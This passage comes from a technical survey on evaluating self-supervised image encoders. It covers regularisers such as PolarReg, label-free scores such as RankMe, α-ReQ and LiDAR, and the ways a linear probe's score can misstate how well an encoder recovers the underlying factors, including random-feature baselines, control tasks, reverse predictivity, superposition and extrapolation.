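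To test this, they replaced SIGReg with a regulariser that matches the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them to those of an isotropic Gaussian. They trained with and without an extra term that makes length and direction independent. The table shows linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet-100, averaged over three runs, and a measure of the dependence between length and direction.

| Regulariser | Accuracy (%) | Dependence |
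|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.9 | 86.8 |
| Lengths, angles and independence | 80.0 | 18.7 |
| Lengths and angles only | 81.0 | 114.7 |

A refined version called PolarReg reached 82.4%. On the full ImageNet, after 100 epochs, PolarReg scored 75.5% with a ViT-B and 77.2% with the larger ViT-L, while LeJEPA scored 72.1% and 75.6%. The lead with the ViT-L is uncertain because Balestriero and LeCun reported 77.1% for their ViT-L, using a probe trained alongside the encoder.

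These gains support dropping the independence requirement, but they are poor evidence for unequal variances. On Tiny ImageNet, the version with targets only for lengths and angles had a participation ratio of 49 to 53, so its features were spread more evenly than LeJEPA's. Das and Chaudhari prove that if the lengths and angles match their targets exactly, the mean square of the features is close to 1 in every direction (between 0.875 and 1.125 with 256 features), even if length and direction are dependent. PolarReg therefore comes closer than LeJEPA to equal variances, which are preferable under the argument for linear probes. It departs from the Gaussian by allowing length and direction to be dependent, but that argument doesn't rely on their independence.

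All of these experiments use classification. In regression, a dependence between length and direction could have a different effect, since a linear probe's predictions scale with the length of the feature vector. For example, an ambiguous photograph of a distant dog might get a short vector, which would pull the predicted distance towards the average.

### Predicting a probe's score without labels

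If the spread of the features affects probes, we might also be able to use it to pick the best encoder before collecting labels. Several scores are designed to do this using the feature spectrum, which is the list of variances along the principal components.

RankMe, which Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, introduced, measures how many directions the features effectively use. If $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the feature matrix, each proportional to the standard deviation along one principal component when the features are centred, then

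$$\mathrm{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

It equals the number of features when the spread is perfectly even. For the encoders in the two-feature example, it is 2 and 1.62.

Garrido and colleagues justify the score with a limit on what a linear probe can fit. With features of rank $R$, a probe can't fit a set of targets perfectly if the targets vary in many more than $R$ independent directions. This limit matters with 1,000 classes, but it matters little for a single regression target, because one feature is enough to predict the target perfectly if the target is a linear function of that feature.

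In tests on 110 models from five joint-embedding methods, models with higher RankMe usually had better probe accuracy than others trained by the same method. Choosing training settings by RankMe instead of labels lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than half a point on average. Garrido and colleagues describe a high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and warn against using RankMe to compare different methods.

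#### α-ReQ and the ideal spectrum

Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022) observed in *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* that the variances along successive principal components often follow a power law, $\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$. The α-ReQ score is based on a fit of this curve, and values of $\alpha$ near 1 count as best. A theoretical result for linear networks with infinitely many features motivates this target, and recordings of neurons responding to images suggest a similar value.

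α-ReQ and RankMe disagree about what a good spectrum looks like. RankMe is highest at $\alpha=0$, which is also LeJEPA's target. At $\alpha=1$, the first of 100 features has 100 times the variance of the last.

In a search over learning rates for VICReg, α-ReQ selected a model whose projection-head outputs gave 36.2% accuracy on ImageNet, while RankMe selected the best model, at 59.7%. Garrido and colleagues found that the power law fits those outputs poorly. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) reports that how well the power law fits is a better indicator of a layer's quality than the fitted value of $\alpha$.

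#### LiDAR

A linear map can give features almost any spectrum without changing what an unpenalised probe can predict. In *LiDAR*, Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) use this to argue against scores based on the spectrum alone. They also note that a random encoder can have a high effective rank.

LiDAR uses views to separate informative variation from the rest. Let $\Sigma_b$ be the covariance of the average features of different images, and $\Sigma_w$ the covariance of the views of one image around their average, plus a small constant on the diagonal. LiDAR applies a formula like RankMe's to the eigenvalues of

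$$\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}.$$

An eigenvalue is large if the feature differs between images but barely changes between views of the same image. Ignoring the small constant, a feature with a correlation of 0.9 between views has an eigenvalue of 9, and one with a correlation of 0.5 has an eigenvalue of 1. Rescaling the features doesn't change these values.

Thilak and colleagues trained encoders with different settings, ranked them by each score, and compared each ranking with the ranking by linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet. The table gives Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings agree completely. Data2vec, like I-JEPA, predicts the features of masked regions.

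| Training method | RankMe | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| VICReg | 0.21 | 0.81 |

LiDAR's advantage over RankMe depends on how the encoders differ. When Thilak and colleagues drew all of I-JEPA's settings at random, the correlation with accuracy was 0.83 for RankMe and 0.84 for LiDAR. Computing RankMe on augmented images raised its correlation to 0.90, though LiDAR still chose a better encoder than RankMe there. With VICReg's high-dimensional projection-head outputs, LiDAR's correlation with accuracy was sometimes negative. LiDAR also depends on how a method generates views, which makes it difficult to compare methods.

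#### A test across 260 encoders

A user choosing among published encoders has to compare different methods and architectures. In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) tested several scores in this setting, using 260 supervised and self-supervised encoders and six classification datasets. They fitted the probes by least squares with a small penalty.

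The rank correlation between RankMe and probe accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.46. Much of this correlation seems to reflect the number of features, because dividing RankMe by that number left correlations between −0.55 and 0.01. For α-ReQ, the correlation was statistically insignificant on almost every dataset. This test is harder than the designers intended, at least for RankMe, so it doesn't contradict the earlier results for encoders trained by one method.

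The ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value is higher when the features are less evenly spread. Surprisingly, a higher ratio correlated with higher probe accuracy on four of the six datasets. Arputharaj and colleagues attribute this to the least-squares solver, because most of the correlations disappeared when they used a nearest-neighbour classifier. There was no sign that encoders with a more even spread by this measure gave better linear probes.

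The most reliable score was intrinsic dimension, which uses nearest-neighbour distances to estimate how many numbers are needed to locate a point on the surface where the feature vectors lie. Lower values were associated with higher accuracy on all six datasets, with correlations from −0.18 to −0.76. The correlation was strongest for object recognition and weakest for scenes and satellite images. These results are compatible with a high RankMe being useful, since a curved surface with few dimensions can extend in many linear directions.

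#### A regression test with known factors

In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) compared label-free scores with regression performance. He trained small encoders with a simplified version of LeJEPA on synthetic images controlled by three known quantities, two for shape and one for energy. The two views in each training pair shared all three quantities and differed only in their random graininess. At each checkpoint, he fitted ridge regressions to predict the three quantities from the frozen features and averaged the R-squared values.

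In nine of ten runs, the average R-squared rose, then fell abruptly and never returned to its peak. Over the same epochs, the training loss kept falling and RankMe rose. In nearly every encoder that declined, the same combination of the three quantities became harder to recover, while other combinations remained recoverable. Nonlinear probes showed the drop too, but Kakati notes that another readout might still recover the missing information, so the encoders may not have lost it.

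Eight of the 11 label-free signals that Kakati tracked, including RankMe and LiDAR, were better for runs that declined than for similar runs that didn't. Choosing a checkpoint by the lowest loss, the highest RankMe or the highest LiDAR lowered R-squared by a median of 0.21 compared with the best checkpoint, the same as taking the last one. α-ReQ moved in the right direction during the decline, but it favoured early checkpoints, which reduced R-squared in runs that had no decline.

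Effective rank can rise during such a decline because it measures how evenly the features spread, regardless of what they encode. SIGReg also acted on the output of the projection head, where RankMe was near its maximum before the decline and at the end of training. The even spread in that output did not stop a core feature from becoming harder to read in the layer the probe uses.

Balestriero and LeCun found that LeJEPA's training loss had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with probe accuracy, which rose to almost 0.99 after an adjustment for the weight on SIGReg. This seems to conflict with Kakati's results, but Balestriero and LeCun compared models trained with different settings, whereas Kakati followed individual runs. A loss can rank finished encoders well without tracking a decline within one run.

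The choice of views mattered more than any of the scores. No run declined when the shapes in the two views were only partly correlated. The recovery theorem of Klindt and colleagues also requires the latent variables to differ between views, but it describes the best possible encoder, not what happens during training. None of the ten runs of a masked autoencoder trained on the same images declined, while three of ten LeJEPA runs did, even with SIGReg at its recommended weight. Kakati used one image generator and only two views per image, so it is unclear how often the decline occurs with photographs and the full LeJEPA recipe.

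## Why a good probe score does not prove recovery

With labels, we can measure a probe's error directly instead of relying on label-free scores, but the error is not a reliable sign of recovery either. A probe can predict well from an encoder that has learned nothing, or badly from features that are exact linear functions of the core features.

### Random features as a baseline

Take a network with random weights that nobody has trained. Each of its features is an arbitrary nonlinear function $\psi_\omega(x)$ of the input, where $\omega$ stands for the random weights behind it. No single feature need resemble the target. But one can often write a smooth target as a weighted average over all the features the network could have had:

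$$y(x)=\mathbb E_\omega\big[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\big].$$

The $p$ features it does have are a random sample of these, so the sample average

$$\hat y(x)=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\beta(\omega_i)\,\psi_{\omega_i}(x)$$

approximates the target. This average is linear in the features, so a linear probe can compute it. If no feature exceeds $K$ in size and the mean square of $\beta$ is at most $R^2$, the expected squared error is at most $K^2R^2/p$.

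Kutluozen and colleagues use this argument, which goes back to Rahimi and Recht (2007), to explain why probes succeed on random encoders. With $K=1$ and $R=5$, 2,500 random features are enough to reduce the error to 0.01. A target that changes more rapidly with the input needs a larger $R$, and at $R=50$ the bound requires 250,000 features for the same error.

The argument proves that good weights exist, but estimating 2,500 of them takes far more labels than fitting a single feature that equals the target. With plenty of labels, the two encoders can get nearly the same score.

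In time-series forecasting, pretrained features often do no better than features from an untrained network. Major and colleagues pretrained encoders with seven methods and fitted linear probes to forecast the next 96 to 720 values in seven datasets. The pretrained features gave a lower mean squared error than those from an untrained copy of the network in only 9 of 49 comparisons. On one measure of anomaly detection, however, the same pretraining beat the untrained copy in 33 of 35 comparisons.

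### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe succeeds at labelling parts of speech because of the representation or because the probe itself can learn the task. They studied ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for every word in a sentence. Their control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, and the word keeps that tag wherever it appears. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

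A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Its score on the real parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about grammar in ELMo, because it did almost as well on the random tags. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. Selectivity and accuracy can rank layers differently. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

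*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks remove the ambiguity of real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control-task accuracy dropped substantially on a random model. The control score therefore depends on the features as well as the probe, and low selectivity may just mean that the features make words easy to identify.

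A control task for regression on photographs could assign every dog a random number and test the probe on new photographs of the same dogs. This shows how much the probe can memorise. A simpler control is to train the probe on an untrained encoder, which shows how much of the original score comes from pretraining.

### How much of the representation the factors occupy

An encoder can beat its untrained copy on every factor and still devote most of its variance to other things. Kutluozen and colleagues define a stricter standard, which they call a linear world model. If $\tilde z$ is the vector of latent variables after whitening, the features must have the form

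$$f(x)=W\tilde z(x)+\mu+\varepsilon(x),\qquad \mathbb E\|\varepsilon(x)\|^2\le\sigma^2\|W\|_F^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with the latent variables and $\sigma^2$ is small. The quantity $\|W\|_F^2$ is the variance that the latent variables contribute linearly, and $\sigma^2$ limits the size of everything else relative to it. When $\sigma^2=0$, this is the affine recovery of the identifiability theorems.

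Their main test is reverse predictivity. It fits a linear regression that predicts the features from the latent variables, whereas a forward probe predicts the latent variables from the features. The reverse R-squared is the share of the features' total variance that this regression explains. Suppose an encoder has 100 uncorrelated features with variance 1, two of which are the latent variables. A forward probe predicts both latent variables perfectly, but the reverse R-squared is only 0.02.

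A linear function of $r$ latent variables can vary in at most $r$ directions. The reverse R-squared therefore has a ceiling, the share of variance in the top $r$ principal components:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}}\le C_r=\frac{\sum_{i\le r}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

In the example, the raw score of 0.02 looks poor, but the encoder reaches the full ceiling, which is also 0.02. The same would always be true of LeJEPA's ideal encoder, which has equal variance in every direction. With 768 features and 12 latent variables, its reverse R-squared could not exceed 0.016, however well it recovered those variables.

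Kutluozen and colleagues add two tests. To measure spectral concentration, they take the top $r$ principal components, rescale them to equal variance and calculate how much of that variance a linear function of the latent variables explains. For the transfer test, they fit a probe on images in one visual style and apply it to images in another.

#### A simulation with known latent variables

They first tried the tests on small two-layer ReLU networks with 1,024 features. Each network's input was a set of 256 fixed random cosine functions of two latent variables, which were drawn uniformly from a square. They left some networks untrained and used labels to train others to predict the latent variables.

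The forward R-squared was 1.00 for all the networks, but the reverse R-squared was about 0.2 for untrained networks, 0.78 for trained ones and 0.99 for those trained with weight decay. Weight decay penalises large weights, which discourages networks from keeping the latent variables in directions with little variance. Two networks with perfect forward scores can therefore differ in structure even when both have learned the task.

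The other tests separated the networks less clearly at this width. Spectral concentration was 0.71 for untrained networks and close to 1 for trained ones. When the researchers fitted probes on the inner part of the square and tested them on the rest, wide untrained networks did almost as well as trained ones.

#### SVG-World

To test pretrained encoders, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of drawn scenes with four people and two animals. The targets are the 12 coordinates of their positions. The scenes come in two styles, underwater and western, with 10,000 images each. The table compares DINOv3-B/16, a mid-sized DINOv3 encoder with 768 features, to an untrained copy.

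| Measure | DINOv3-B/16 | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², same ridge penalty for both | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², penalty tuned for each | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with the target in the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Tuning the penalty cut the forward gap from 0.55 to 0.25. The untrained features had 14 to 29 times less variance, so a fixed penalty shrank their coefficients much more.

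Simpler baselines had a higher forward R-squared than DINOv3's 0.91. An untrained ResNet-50, with 2,048 features, reached 0.95, compared with 0.93 for a pretrained one. A linear probe on the image pixels, reduced to 32 by 32, reached 0.995. DINOv3's score is therefore no evidence that it had to learn the positions, since a linear probe can predict them more accurately from the pixels.

The reverse score separates the encoders much better, but it doesn't measure how well they support prediction. The next table compares three sizes of DINOv3, with tuned penalties.

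| Encoder | Features | Forward R², pretrained | Forward R², untrained | Reverse R², pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S/16 | 384 | 0.855 | 0.45 | 0.257 |
| DINOv3-B/16 | 768 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.188 |
| DINOv3-L/16 | 1,024 | 0.914 | 0.74 | 0.169 |

As the encoders grow, the forward R-squared rises and the reverse R-squared falls. The larger encoders encode positions at least as well, but positions make up a smaller share of what they encode. The untrained copies improve faster than the pretrained encoders, as one would expect if more random features make the targets easier to fit.

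The transfer test matters most to anyone who wants to use the probe, and Kutluozen and colleagues consider it the strongest sign of learned structure. Using averaged patch features, they found that pretraining raised the correlation with the target by 0.41 within a style and by 0.42 across styles. But the pretrained encoder's correlation still fell from 0.91 to 0.65 when the style changed.

R-squared fell much further, to as low as −58.8 for probes transferred on the encoder's main output vector, because the features have different scales in the two styles. After the researchers rescaled the predictions using labels from the new style, the R-squared was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. The reverse R-squared also did not predict which encoders would transfer well. The pretrained ResNet-50 had the highest reverse R-squared, 0.325, but its correlation across styles was 0.27, lower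 than its untrained copy's 0.46.

#### Benchmarks where the pattern reverses

On three standard datasets of simple objects with known factors, DINOv3-B/16's forward score was at least as high as that of its untrained copies, but its reverse R-squared was lower.

| Dataset | Forward R², pretrained | Forward R², untrained | Reverse R², pretrained | Reverse R², untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
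| 3D Shapes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

These images show one object against a plain background, so position, size and colour account for much of the variation between pixels. The reverse R-squared of the raw pixels on 3D Shapes was 0.84. An untrained encoder whose output stays close to its input can therefore get a high score. After dividing each score by the ceiling, the pretrained encoder scores higher than the untrained one on MPI3D (0.53 against 0.42) but not on the other two datasets.

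The comparison also depends on how the researchers code the factors. On 3D Shapes, DINOv3's reverse score was 0.56 below the untrained score when they coded cyclic factors as a sine and a cosine, but 0.08 above it when they coded every factor as a single number. On 20,000 CelebA photographs, with the 40 attributes as factors, pretrained encoders reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling and untrained ones reached 7% to 11%, similar to the result on SVG-World.

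Kutluozen and colleagues treat their tests only as necessary conditions for a linear world model of the chosen factors, so a low score rules one out but a high score doesn't establish one. An encoder also scores low if it represents a factor faithfully but along a curve or in a direction with little variance, so a low reverse score is compatible with complete feature recovery. The score is more useful for judging claims about how a model organises its inputs.

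### When linear features defeat a linear probe

A low probe score can also mislead. When there are more factors than features, a linear probe can fail to recover the factors even if the encoder's features are linear in every factor.

In a set of photographs that each contain either a dog or a cat, suppose a single feature equals the dog's size minus the cat's size, where an absent animal has size zero. The feature is exactly linear in both factors, and replacing its negative values with zero recovers the dog's size perfectly. But if the two animals are equally common and their sizes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best linear probe for the dog's size has an R-squared of only 0.8, because it also responds to differences in size between cats.

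Researchers call this arrangement superposition. It works when few factors are active at once, so that a nonlinear method can figure out which ones they are. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, compare how many features each kind of method needs. With $N$ factors of which $k$ are active, nonlinear recovery needs a number of features of order $k\log(N/k)$, and linear recovery of order

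$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac Nk .$$

For a million factors with 100 active, the nonlinear method needs about 920 features and the linear one about 20,000, ignoring constants. A typical language model has a few thousand features per layer, enough only for the nonlinear method.

#### Tests on new combinations

Their main experiments use synthetic data with 50 to 10,000 factors, usually ten of them active, mixed linearly into fewer features. The target is whether the first factor exceeds 0.5. In training, the first factor appears only with factors from the first half of the list, and in the test only with factors from the second half. This is hard for a linear probe because the factors share features and because the first factor's usual companions in training offer a shortcut.

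Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the probe with sparse coding, which searches for a few active factors that reproduce the observed features. Given the true mixing matrix, sparse coding reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations, whatever the number of factors, so the features did contain the information. With up to 500 factors, sparse coding that had to learn the matrix from data scored 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the probe. In a setting with 100 factors and 47 features, it scored 0.88, compared with 0.68 for the probe. With thousands of factors, it failed to learn the matrix and scored lower than the probe.

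In the same experiments, a linear probe scored well without recovering the factors. With 10,000 factors, the probe's outputs had an average correlation of only 0.07 with the true factors. Its output for the first factor still separated the two classes well in the new combinations, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.93.

The differences were small on features from a real language model, Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy across eight text-classification datasets was 95.8% for sparse coding, 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder, which replaces the search with a trained encoder. A corrigendum changed the presentation of these results, mainly by reporting standard errors instead of standard deviations, but not the claims. The text datasets don't withhold any combinations, so the evidence for failure on new combinations comes only from synthetic data. All the targets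 were yes-or-no labels, and none of the experiments shows how much superposition self-supervised image encoders have.

### Regression outside the training distribution

A probe with an excellent score can fail badly on values it hasn't seen. Suppose an encoder's only feature is the square of a dog's distance from the camera, and the labelled photographs cover distances from 1 to 2 metres. The square is nearly linear in distance over that range, so the probe has an R-squared of 0.993. But it predicts 6.0 metres for a dog at 4 metres, and its R-squared on photographs taken from 3 to 4 metres is −21.

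Such values occur in practice. In robot experiments, *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) uses linear probes to predict the positions of an object and the robot's wrist. It reports any R-squared below −1 as −1, because a probe that extrapolates can have errors many times larger than the target's variance.

If the features were an affine function of the latent variables everywhere, which is recovery in a strong sense, a probe fitted on part of the range would work on the rest. A score within the training range can't measure this practical benefit.

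#### Encoders that never saw the new values

In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested whether models could predict factors such as size and position beyond the range in the training images. They trained more than 2,000 models with 17 approaches, which included unsupervised encoders with a small network as the predictor and supervised networks trained end to end, but no linear probes.

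Performance fell sharply on unseen values, most of all on MPI3D's photographs of real objects. When a value lay outside the training range, the models tended to predict one between the training average and the truth. The errors were mostly confined to the unfamiliar factor. For example, a model tested on objects larger than any in training could still predict their position.

When Schott and colleagues replaced the encoder with the true factors, in shuffled order and with some signs flipped, the predictor reached an R-squared of at least 0.99 on the test images. This is direct evidence that recovering the factors helps regression outside the training range. The encoders designed to separate the factors did not recover them, and they did worse than supervised networks on values outside that range. Schott and colleagues also point out that identifiability theorems guarantee recovery only on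 the training distribution.

#### Encoders with broader pretraining

Results are better when only the probe has to extrapolate. Kutluozen and colleagues drew simple faces and fitted probes on part of one factor's range. On ordinary test images, an untrained encoder predicted the face's radius about as well as DINOv3, but on radii outside the fitted range, the R-squared was 0.96 for DINOv3 and 0.20 for the untrained encoder. For skin hue, both encoders had a negative R-squared outside the range, partly because hue is circular and a linear probe can't model the wrap from 1 back to 0.

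Ding (2026) ran a larger test in *Beyond the Training Cameras* with eight frozen models, including DINOv2, a masked autoencoder, image-text encoders and image generators. The images show two spheres whose centres stay at the same pixels while the camera moves around them. Ding fitted a linear probe on circular camera paths to predict the sine and cosine of the viewing direction, then tested it on elliptical paths, some of which went far from any training camera.

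For comparison, Ding trained a small network on measurements of the spheres and their shadows, such as their areas and offsets. Within the range of the training cameras, this network was as accurate as the probes on the pretrained models. Outside that range, its average error rose to 63 degrees, while the probes on seven of the eight models had errors of 6 to 8 degrees. The probe on the eighth, the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, had an error of 22 degrees. For some other shapes, whose appearance also depends on the camera's height, the probes failed to extrapolate.

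The results may differ so much because Ding's models had probably seen similar viewpoints in pretraining, whereas Schott and colleagues' encoders had mostly learned from the restricted images. A small set of labels can then be enough for a wide range of inputs, provided the encoder's own training covered that range.

Ding also measured how much of the features' variation along a camera path depends linearly on the sine and cosine of the direction, which is close to a reverse R-squared. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest value of the eight models and the worst extrapolation. The masked autoencoder had a lower value but one of the most accurate probes. Eight models and one target are too few to be conclusive, but the results are evidence against using reverse predictivity as a substitute for testing the probe outside its training range.

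#### New combinations of familiar values

New inputs may also combine familiar values in unfamiliar ways. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) study factors with two values each. They prove that if linear classifiers fitted on different subsets of the combinations are correct on every combination and agree in their probabilities, the features must be a sum of one vector per factor. Changing one factor must also move the features at right angles to the change from any other.

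They then fitted linear probes on 10% of the combinations in three datasets and tested the probes on unseen combinations. For pretrained encoders, including three generations of DINO, a sum of this kind explained 40% to 60% of the variance in the directions the probes used. Encoders for which the sum explained more of the variance were more accurate on the unseen combinations. The probes were classifiers, even for factors such as position, so the study doesn't show how large the errors would be in regression.

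### When in-distribution prediction is enough

A hospital that wants to estimate ejection fraction doesn't need to know whether its encoder recovered the anatomy of the heart if the new scans come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. The probe's error on held-out scans is then a fair estimate of the error to expect, even if the probe relies on random features or on a shortcut that holds in both sets of scans.

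However, the held-out data must match the intended use. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* splits its robot recordings by episode so that frames from the same episode don't appear in both the training and the test data. The hospital should split its scans by patient for the same reason. If it plans to buy a new scanner, it should test the probe on scans from that machine. The SVG-World result suggests that the hospital may also need new labels to rescale the predictions.

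The distinction also matters when editing the features a probe reads in order to change a model's behaviour. Ding tried this in PixArt-α, an image generator whose features encode the viewing direction in a plane shared by all scenes. Moving the features within that plane altered the objects in the generated image but did not change the viewing direction.
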